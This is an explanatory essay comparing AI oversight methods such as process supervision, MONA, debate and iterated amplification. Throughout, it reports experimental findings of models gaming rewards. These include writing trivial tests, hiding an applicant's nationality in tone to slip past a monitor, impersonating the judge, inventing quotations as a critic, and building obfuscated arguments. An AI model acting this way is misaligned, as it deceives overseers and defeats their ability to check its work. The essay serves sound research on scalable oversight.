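Adding a reward model complicated the comparison, because supervising only outcomes can still teach a model to favor good steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict only whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions agreed more with human labels for the individual steps (85 percent) than with the labels it had trained on (77 percent). They suspect that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. When the outcome-trained model learned from this reward model, the share of its correct-answer solutions that contained reasoning mistakes fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

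Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside math. Bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer in math, but manipulating users may get an assistant better ratings.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder math problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict these labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If a solution has ten steps and each is 95 percent likely to be correct, its score is about 0.60.

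The researchers then had the reward model choose the best of many solutions to each problem. Its choices were right on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On recent science and math exams, it got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

The two large reward models had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both methods. Supervising steps still worked better than supervising outcomes, which they think is because it makes credit assignment easier. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed provides much less information than learning that its first error is in step 6.

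This result seems to conflict with the similar error rates in grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision pulls ahead when there is more of it. They describe the result as a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. However, they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would learn to exploit a reward model that scores steps.

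Human labels for steps are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a solution is stopped after some step, a model finishes it many times, and the right answers are counted. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step might get a score of 0.75. This produces a lot of data without human labelers. But the score measures how often a step leads to a rewarded outcome, and a person reading the step might not understand why it does.

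People who judge an agent's individual steps need to understand the task. An agent can learn to design computer chips from measurements of their power use and area, but someone who judges each design decision has to know about chip design. Uesato and colleagues expected process supervision to need help from methods such as amplification or debate to stay competitive. Amplification could help the rater understand more of the steps, and approval-based amplification would then train on the ratings.

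### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related form of training at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The senior author was Shah, who had questioned Saunders's argument in 2019. The paper describes Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as a similar idea.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses each action to maximize its current reward plus expected later rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to zero. The agent maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

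In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for a test depended on whether it was valid and correct, not on whether the ten tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Both versions used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead training counted them.

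In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change.

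Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on outcomes. For each rewritten application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the rewriting agent received approval if that decision was right. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through its tone, although it was still maximizing only the reward for its current step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against scoring steps by letting a model finish the task, which is how the automatic method in *MM-PRM* scores them.

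Approval must instead be based on a prediction. The safest version they describe rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge whether the action would help the agent. The overseer could also ask a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. But traders in that market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan application, correctly predict a high reward, and not mention that the agent is cheating.

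An amplified overseer is a more capable predictor of this kind, so the same thing could happen in approval-based amplification. If H's helpers predict that a step will score well without explaining why, H may approve an exploit that nobody on the team has described as an exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat. They think it would be difficult or impossible for MONA to learn anything like "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could still mostly detect and fix. The experiments were small, with only two steps in the tasks that used language models. They show that looking less far ahead can remove an incentive to cheat, but they don't show how much ability a capable agent would lose on a long project.

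People also need to be able to see each step to supervise it. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report drawing on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warn that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The road closure in the bridge example is also a single answer, so an agent trained myopically would choose it whether or not the argument for it was sound. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and improving the overseer's judgment. For the road closure, it would help if another agent had a reason to point out that the paradox doesn't apply.

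## Debate and the claim that it is nearly equivalent to amplification

Debate gives a second agent a reason to point out the first agent's mistakes. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI agents answer the same question and then argue in front of a human judge. If one agent tells the city to close a road because of the paradox, the other can win by showing that the paradox doesn't apply there.

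The game works like this:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

The agents can be two copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without holding the debate.

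The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both agents is to be honest and convincing. Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to settle whether the claim is true for a given kind of question.

The main example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first agent, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after every statement, and the debate ends when one agent can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a good enough rebuttal to Alaska. The agents follow one line of argument through a much larger tree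 of points and counterpoints, so they never list everything relevant to the choice.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. Suppose the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. Alice has to split each disputed count into two halves, and Bob picks the half to dispute next:

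| Round | Disputed claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. The judge has checked four small sums and one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had truthfully said six, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

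More generally, if the judge can carry out any quick (polynomial-time) calculation and both agents play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate, since the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

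Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because human judges aren't algorithms and may reject a sound argument if they dislike its conclusion. Prime counts can also be added up from their parts, unlike the advantages of a transit system. Irving and colleagues weren't sure that following a single line of argument gives the right verdict when many kinds of evidence have to be weighed together.

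### Two claims about amplification

In the discussion under Vika's post, Leike called debate an instance of amplification. Christiano disagreed, at least on a first look. In debate, the agents learn from a judge's verdict on a contest between them, not from an amplified version of themselves. Debate fits the two-part scheme only loosely, by treating the judge who has just heard a debate as an amplified system.

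Christiano and Irving believed that debate is "nearly equivalent" to iterated amplification, in the sense that probably either both will work or neither will. This forecast doesn't depend on how anyone classifies them, because whether two schemes belong to the same category doesn't determine whether they share weaknesses. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, made a weaker claim on the podcast AXRP (2021), calling the two "pretty closely related".

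### The case for near-equivalence

The case for near-equivalence starts from factored cognition, the idea that a question can be broken down into subquestions that people can handle. Amplification can only answer questions that break down this way, and debate can only settle a question if there is an argument for the right answer whose steps a person can check. Barnes and Christiano treat these as roughly the same condition in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments. In their view, a checkable argument exists if a large HCH tree could work out the answer. If the most important questions don't break down like this, both methods fail on them.

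Both methods also have to learn from a small part of a huge tree. In amplification, H would ask one copy of the agent how many primes there are from 1 to 8 and another how many there are from 9 to 16, then add 4 and 2. These questions form the same tree as in the debate, but amplification trains on one level at a time, while debate follows one path from top to bottom. Irving and colleagues point out that computer scientists can define PSPACE either by games of limited length or by recursion of limited depth. Debate resembles the game, and amplification resembles the recursion.

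Finally, debate and amplification rely on similar human abilities. According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying to a human judge is harder than arguing against the lie, and amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning the lie when a person also asks the questions. They also match the parts of the two systems. In amplification, the model that answers questions corresponds to one debater, and the model that combines the answers corresponds to the judge. The model that asks subquestions corresponds to the other debater, except that it learns from human examples instead of by trying to win. Researchers could remove this difference by training the questioner to expose inconsistencies, or by training debaters on statements written by people.

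This is a good argument that debate and amplification will both fail if factored cognition is false. It is a weaker argument that both will succeed if factored cognition is true, because each method also has its own requirements. The possible adjustments show that researchers could build a method between the two, but not that the original methods would work equally well.

### Independent helpers and interested parties

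In imitative amplification, the copy that counts the primes from 9 to 16 doesn't know what total anyone wants and gains nothing by answering 3 instead of the correct 2. In debate, Alice has already claimed that there are seven primes and can win only by defending that claim. Irving and colleagues considered using a new agent for each statement, so that later agents would have no reason to defend earlier lies. But the judge would then have to rate every statement separately, which may be much harder than picking a winner.

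An independent copy can still be wrong. If it has mistakenly learned that 9 is prime, H gets a total of seven and nobody objects, whereas in a debate Bob would have a reason to object. Imitative amplification is therefore more vulnerable than debate to innocent mistakes but less vulnerable to persuasive lies. There is no obvious reason why solving one of these problems should require solving the other. The contrast is smaller with approval-based amplification, where the agent, like a debater, is trained to please whoever rates it.

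Hubinger describes a version of debate in which the second agent must defend the second most likely answer. That agent must argue for things it doesn't believe, so a safety check meant to rule out deception would need an exception for it. Under the original rules, the second agent could agree with the first.

The two methods also differ in who thinks of the questions. Suppose there are 1,000 vacation destinations and the judge can compare any two. A debate needs only two moves, in which Alice names the best destination and Bob fails to name a better one. Amplification would need about ten levels of comparisons, like a knockout tournament. The number of levels may not matter much, but the people in an imitative tree also have to think of the right comparisons. If a transit design has a fatal flaw that no person would ask about, Bob might still find it, so debate could work where imitative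 amplification failed. Irving and colleagues note that training the questioner adversarially removes this advantage, but does so by making amplification more like debate.

### How far each method reaches in theory

Hubinger compared the proposals by asking which problems a person could trust a perfectly trained model to solve, if the person can only do quick calculations. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives his updated list. Computer scientists believe that each class in the table is larger than the one above it:

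| Proposal | Reaches at least | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with a reasonable amount of memory |
| Imitative amplification (weak HCH), approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Solutions can be checked in exponential time |
| Imitative amplification (strong HCH) | R | Anything a computer can decide |

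Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was challenged later, so a dishonest debater has trouble giving consistent answers.

Amplification reaches EXP because a short question can require a very long chain of work. For example, H can answer "What state is the machine in after a billion steps?" by asking about the step before. The next person does the same, which creates a chain of a billion calls in which each person does very little.

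These results don't put either method clearly ahead. Debate with cross-examination ranks above weak HCH and below strong HCH, so the version matters more than whether it is debate or amplification. Better proofs have also moved proposals up the list. In his 2020 overview, Hubinger credited approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling with reaching only NP, and suggested that debate might be significantly more competitive for that reason. The proofs also assume perfect models. If each call in the billion-step chain had a one in a million chance of a mistake, the chain would almost certainly fail.

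### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the debate about primes by knowing which half of each range was wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can often make it impossible for their opponents to know which part of an argument is wrong. In their experiments, people debated physics problems in front of judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debaters could build arguments with a fatal error that neither side could find.

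The method is simplest in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't tell which to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each statement in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 statements is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost always find it true.

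The judge sees little difference between this argument and an honest one of the same size. In the physics debates, honest arguments already had around 30 steps when the researchers had written out less than half of each one. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

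The PSPACE result doesn't rule this out because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters are limited to quick calculations, people can only trust conclusions in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions for which someone can write out the whole argument and have it checked. Debate would still help, but it would no longer let people avoid writing out the whole argument.

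Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might limit amplification too. A reply under their post explains that H might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. For example, H could ask whether a huge number has a prime factor below some point, and whether it has one above that point. The model doesn't find a factor in either range and answers no twice, so H concludes that the number is prime. The reply said a full post on amplification would follow, but a later reader couldn't find one, so this half of the claim has had less scrutiny.

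The problem limits what both methods can do, but it is probably worse for debate. In imitative amplification, H has no reason to split a question in a confusing way and can learn to avoid doing so, provided that the model indicates when it can't answer. Debate rewards an agent for confusing its opponent, so training should make obfuscated arguments more common.

### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers have since tried to repair debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes rules under which the honest side can win with limited computing power. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the drawback is that the debaters have to write out the entire argument. For example, an agent that writes software would have to document every piece of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

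Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, which don't require Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits the problem into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach something the human judge can check.

Alice gains only by being right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice uses the same trick again, Bob will be off by about 1 point in the next round, so an argument that confuses both agents no longer helps Alice.

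An honest Alice can only win with an argument that survives small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. But if an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right, a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The rules reject arguments of this kind whether they are correct or not. This is safer than accepting them all, but some true conclusions may have no stable argument.

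The proof is purely theoretical, and its main theorem needed a corrected definition of stability, which appears in the July 2026 version. Bob's computation can grow very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice makes a few subclaims per round.

The repair depends on two agents with opposing rewards, which imitative amplification doesn't have. If the repair works in practice and nobody finds an equivalent for amplification, debate will have solved a problem that amplification still has. That would be evidence against the forecast that the two methods will either both work or both fail.

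### A planner, a critic and a debate

Debate looks even closer to recursive reward modeling. Leike's planner and helper play something very like a two-move debate. Leike saw three differences. In recursive reward modeling, the user is more closely involved, the agents can use more than text, and the user's judgment doesn't have to be a simple pass or fail.

Recursive reward modeling and debate also differ in what happens after a criticism. Suppose the helper objects that copying the company's files might fail. In Leike's example, the user then decides how serious the objection is. In a longer debate, the planner could answer that the old server will stay in place for a month, and the helper could dispute that. The user then has less to work out alone, but has to follow a longer argument between agents that are each rewarded for winning. Many of the helpers in recursive reward modeling also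 aren't opponents. An agent that summarizes a novel's plot is rewarded for a good summary, whatever the user thinks of the novel.

### What experiments have found

The most direct test of Christiano and Irving's forecast would be to train debate and amplification on the same problems with the same judge, but nobody appears to have done this. The experiments on debate mostly test whether it helps a judge find the truth.

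The first debate experiment, from 2018, used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels and was right 59.4 percent of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two agents that could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully, and then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest agent won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest agent won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, so their task was quite unlike an argument in words.

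*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In 2022, short debates between people about long texts did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 experiment found that debate helped when skilled people were arguing, but not when GPT-4 was. In 2024, Khan and others got good results with AI debaters that could read a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and others reported more mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. So some of the benefit in earlier experiments may have come from debaters passing on information rather than exposing bad reasoning.

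Many of these studies compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this is a weak comparison, since hearing both sides should obviously beat hearing only the wrong side half the time. They instead measured how much better an agent scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. On 100 grade-school math problems, debate did best of the methods they tested, and extra turns made no difference. The problems may have been too simple to need more turns, in which case the experiment is little evidence about the long chains of subclaims that debate and amplification share.

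The largest recent test with people is more encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 judges for five experiments on little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Questioning a single AI consultant didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Even after a debate, people chose the wrong one of two answers about 42 percent of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

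In those experiments the debaters followed instructions and didn't learn from the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on the verdicts. A Gemini model solved difficult math problems, a copy of it criticized the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answers were right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. This setup is very close to Leike's planner and helper, except that Kenton and colleagues trained both roles at the same time.

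When the solver trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Avoiding the later drop matters more than the extra two points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

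In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected them.

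These results support debate as a training method, but they also show that a lie can be easier to tell than to refute when the judge is weak or the liar can write at length. Imitative amplification has no agent with a reason to invent objections, so it wouldn't fail in this way. Researchers could test the forecast more directly with a similar setup in which the judge puts subquestions to copies of the solver instead of reading a critic's objections. They could then see whether the two methods fail on the same problems.

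## Whether the proposals form one agenda

People who call the 2018 proposals "one agenda" could mean that the proposals fail on the same problems, use the same algorithm or come from the same person. The first can be true even if the other two are false. The participants in the November 2018 exchange switched between these meanings, which is part of why Leike and Christiano only partly agreed.

### The exchange

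In a comment on Vika's post, Wei Dai asked whether DeepMind's proposal was a subset of Christiano's agenda. Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure, and that other people also seemed to struggle to understand it. While developing recursive reward modeling, his team had understood amplification as a quite different method, which they ended up calling "imitating expert reasoning" after consulting Christiano and Stuhlmüller.

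This misunderstanding probably came from the two texts Leike named as the clearest accounts of what Christiano was trying to do, Cotra's post and the October 2018 paper. Both mainly describe agents that learn to copy the amplified system. But Christiano usually had reinforcement learning in mind for distillation, so recursive reward modeling was closer to the version he intended than imitating expert reasoning was.

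Leike then described amplification, as he now understood it, as a broad framework for training machine learning systems with a human in the loop. He listed five instances and wrote, "It's not obvious to me what isn't." He passed the question on to Christiano, who replied point by point:

| Leike's claim | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling is an instance of amplification | It fits the framework, though DeepMind seems to have arrived at it mostly independently |
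| Debate is an instance | Not on a first look, but the two are nearly equivalent |
| Factored cognition is an instance | It is a way to split up reasoning, which people could use for amplification or study for other reasons |
| The framework has a human in the loop | The human isn't essential |
| It's hard to see what the framework excludes | It describes the most natural way to train AI with current techniques, so other people will probably arrive at it too |

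Leike's two remaining examples were imitating expert reasoning and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Christiano didn't dispute either. He hoped that work on iterated amplification in general would help people analyze recursive reward modeling, and expected people to learn something about the prospects of the general framework from experience with recursive reward modeling.

The DeepMind paper had already answered part of Wei Dai's question. Leike and colleagues write that recursive reward modeling "can be thought of as" iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning, and they put imitating expert reasoning in the same framework. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind's blog article also made the connection. Wei Dai had seen the citation but still wanted to know what was new, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively.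 In a comment that received no reply, Wei Dai suspected that either the DeepMind team hadn't read Christiano's post or there was some difference Wei Dai had missed.

### A similar scheme from March 2017

Christiano had published a similar scheme in March 2017, 20 months before the DeepMind paper. He wanted to train agents that were as capable as any other reinforcement learning agents and also "benign", which roughly means that they don't work against what people want. The scheme goes like this:

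1. Start with a benign person, H.
2. Learn a reward function from H and use it to train an agent, A. This agent is less capable than H but much faster.
3. Give H an hour to think and let H consult A thousands of times. H and A together form a slower, more capable system.
4. Learn a new reward function from this system and use it to train the next agent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new agent as H's helper.

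Recursive reward modeling follows almost the same steps:

| | Christiano's 2017 scheme | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Learns from a reward based on one person's judgment | Same |
| What the helpers do | Help the person think and make better decisions | Help the person evaluate a result |
| Next agent | Learns from a reward based on the person and the helpers | Same |
| What the overseer has to be able to do | The task itself | Evaluate the outcome |
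| Number of models | A series of agents, or one agent that trains and helps at the same time | A series of agents, possibly copies of one model |
| Safety argument | Induction over the rounds | Induction over the rounds, if errors stay within limits |

The most important difference is in the row about the overseer. In the 2017 scheme, A should be able to do roughly the tasks that its overseer can do and the learning algorithm can master. New abilities come from giving H more help, and training only makes them faster to use. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating is easier than doing, so they expect agents to learn tasks that their users couldn't do themselves.

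In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gives the example of an agent that designs a computer chip too complicated for even an expert to understand fully. The user can still say which properties matter, such as how many calculations the chip performs per second and how hot it gets. One helper reports on the speed and another on the heat, and the user combines their reports into feedback. A reward model then learns to predict the feedback this whole tree of people and helpers would give. In recursive reward modeling, the user and helpers only have to recognize a chip that good, whereas in the 2017 scheme H and the helpers would have to be able to design one, given enough time.

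So the difference was substantial, although neither Leike nor Christiano mentioned it in reply to Wei Dai. It also affects the safety argument, because Christiano's second premise requires the overseer to be "smart enough" compared with the agent in training. An overseer who could do the agent's job meets that requirement more easily than one who can only read reports about the result. The user in Leike's example, for instance, may never hear about a flaw in the chip that affects neither its speed nor its heat.

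The two schemes also share some practical problems. Christiano thought training a long series of agents would be slow, so he preferred a version in which one agent keeps learning while it also helps to set its own rewards. He saw a risk that the agent could manipulate the reward function, and that the manipulated rewards would encourage more manipulation. For example, an agent that persuades H to overrate its work is rewarded for doing so, and becomes better at persuading H. As a precaution, H could sometimes decide without the agent's help, or use an older copy of it. The jointly trained agents that Leike and colleagues suggest would need a similar precaution.

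Christiano gave an example of the extra resources the method might need. In it, learning a reward function adds 10 percent to the resources needed for training. The agent also needs a judgment from the amplified overseer once in every 10,000 runs, and each judgment uses as many resources as 1,000 runs, which adds another 10 percent, for a total of 20 percent. Training a series of agents could require much more, but if each agent took only a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier agents together would add 25 percent to the last one's training time. These figures were targets, and he hadn't measured any of them.

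He put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%", and called the scheme extremely incomplete. The DeepMind paper fills in many of the gaps. Leike and colleagues discuss five obstacles, including agents that exploit the reward model and outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and ten approaches to them. They describe their contribution as bringing existing work together in one coherent account, with significantly more detail. That seems about right, since a research plan this detailed was probably new in November 2018, even though people had already proposed using reward-trained agents to help train the next one.

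### Four meanings of "one agenda"

The claim that the proposals form one agenda could mean at least four things:

- **They share a template.** Each proposal alternates between amplification and distillation.
- **They share an algorithm.** Someone who has built one of them has more or less built the others.
- **They are the same bet.** The proposals will succeed or fail together.
- **They have the same origin.** They grew out of one person's ideas, and that person deserves credit for them.

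One of these claims can be true when another is false. Debate might be the same bet as amplification without fitting the template. Recursive reward modeling fits the template, although Christiano thought DeepMind had mostly found it independently. Leike's complaint that the framework seems to include everything is about the template claim.

### What fits the template

A method fits the template if it has amplification, distillation and a loop that connects them.

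**AlphaGo Zero.** This Go program, published in 2017, has all three. Its neural network looks at a position and suggests moves. A search then uses the network to explore what could happen after each move, which gives better choices than the network alone. Suppose the network gives move A a 60 percent chance and move B 40 percent, but the search spends 20 percent of its effort on A and 80 percent on B. The network then trains to predict 20 and 80, and the next search starts from the improved network. The search is amplification and the training is distillation. (Leike wrote "AlphaGo", but the original 2016 program fits less well, since its network didn't learn from the results of its search.)

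Expert iteration, which another team published in 2017 and tested on the board game Hex, works in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues say their method is very similar. They compare all of these methods to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones in a table. In these methods, a neural network replaces the table.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" identifies one key difference between expert iteration and iterated amplification, which is that only expert iteration has an external objective. The rules of Go determine who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. In iterated amplification, the goal is only implicit in how a person splits up questions and combines the answers. When that person weighs the cost of a transit system against its usefulness, the choice is part of what defines a good design.

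An example in Leike's podcast interview shows this difference within a single game. One could train a chess program by pretending that the rules for winning don't exist and asking an amateur whether a position is checkmate. A helper agent would color the squares under threat to help the amateur tell. This would be recursive reward modeling, because the goal would now come from a person's judgment. Leike didn't think the experiment was worth doing, since machines already play chess well and there were easier ways to study the effect of human mistakes.

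Ordinary human feedback involves distillation but no amplification. If a person compares two draft emails without help and an agent learns from the choice, the person is no better at judging in the tenth round than in the first. If the person asks the latest version of the agent to check the drafts for mistakes, the method becomes a simple case of iterated amplification. A checker from another company would help the person too, but then the agent's own progress wouldn't improve the oversight it gets in the next round.

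In debate, the judge who has just heard both agents is something like an amplified system, but learning from a verdict isn't clearly distillation. Irving was less strict about this than Christiano. He calls debate a version of amplification in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), because both methods explore part of a huge tree. Christiano's definition is based on a different similarity.

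Companies train current reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding. A model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers more common. A model that thinks for ten minutes can solve problems it would get wrong if it had to answer at once, so thinking for longer is a form of amplification. However, the basic method doesn't train a fast model to give those answers without the thinking, so it has no distillation step.

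Some versions do complete the loop. A model makes many attempts at each problem, a program keeps the ones with the right answer, and the model trains on those. If the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, 16 independent attempts will include at least one right answer 97 percent of the time, so the model and the program together are much more capable than the model alone. This is very close to expert iteration, and the goal again comes from outside, here from an answer key.

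| Method | More capable system built from the agent | How the agent learns from it | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert reasoning | Many copies working together | Imitation | The expert's reasoning |
| Recursive reward modeling | A user with earlier agents | Reward | The user's evaluations |
| AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration | A search that uses the network | Mostly imitation | The rules of the game |
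| Ordinary human feedback | None | It learns from an unaided person | The person's judgments |
| Debate | A judge who has heard copies of the agent argue | Verdicts on who won | The judge's verdicts |
| Reasoning models, basic method | The model with more time to think | It doesn't | Checkable answers |
| Reasoning models that train on their own successes | Many attempts and a checker | Imitation | Checkable answers |

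Leike described amplification as training with a human in the loop. That would include ordinary human feedback but exclude AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games against itself. Christiano's definition includes AlphaGo Zero and excludes ordinary human feedback. Leike had difficulty finding something that wasn't amplification, perhaps partly because he used both definitions at once.

In the DeepMind paper, Leike and colleagues discuss six alternatives to their approach. Four are counterexamples because they have no amplification step: imitation learning, myopic reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning (which uses people's behavior to infer what they want) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (which treats the user and the agent as partners in a game where only the user knows the goal at the start).

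So the template does exclude some approaches. But Leike and colleagues also suggest using myopic agents as building blocks in iterated amplification, and imitation learning can be used for the distillation step. Leike's complaint is understandable, because almost any method of training an agent can become part of the template.

Christiano defended the framework by saying he had introduced it mostly as an analysis tool. Before he had it, he could only ask how anyone might train aligned AI. The framework narrowed the possibilities and split the problem into two that looked easier, and he thought his research had become concrete much sooner as a result.

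This is a good defense of the framework, but it makes a method's membership in the framework less important. A mathematician who knows that a proof works by induction knows to look for a starting case and a step, but still has to check that the step is valid. Similarly, researchers who know that a method is an instance of iterated amplification know to ask whether amplification and distillation each keep the agent aligned. AlphaGo Zero fits the template as well as any of the safety proposals do, but it isn't evidence that a capable agent will respect what people want.

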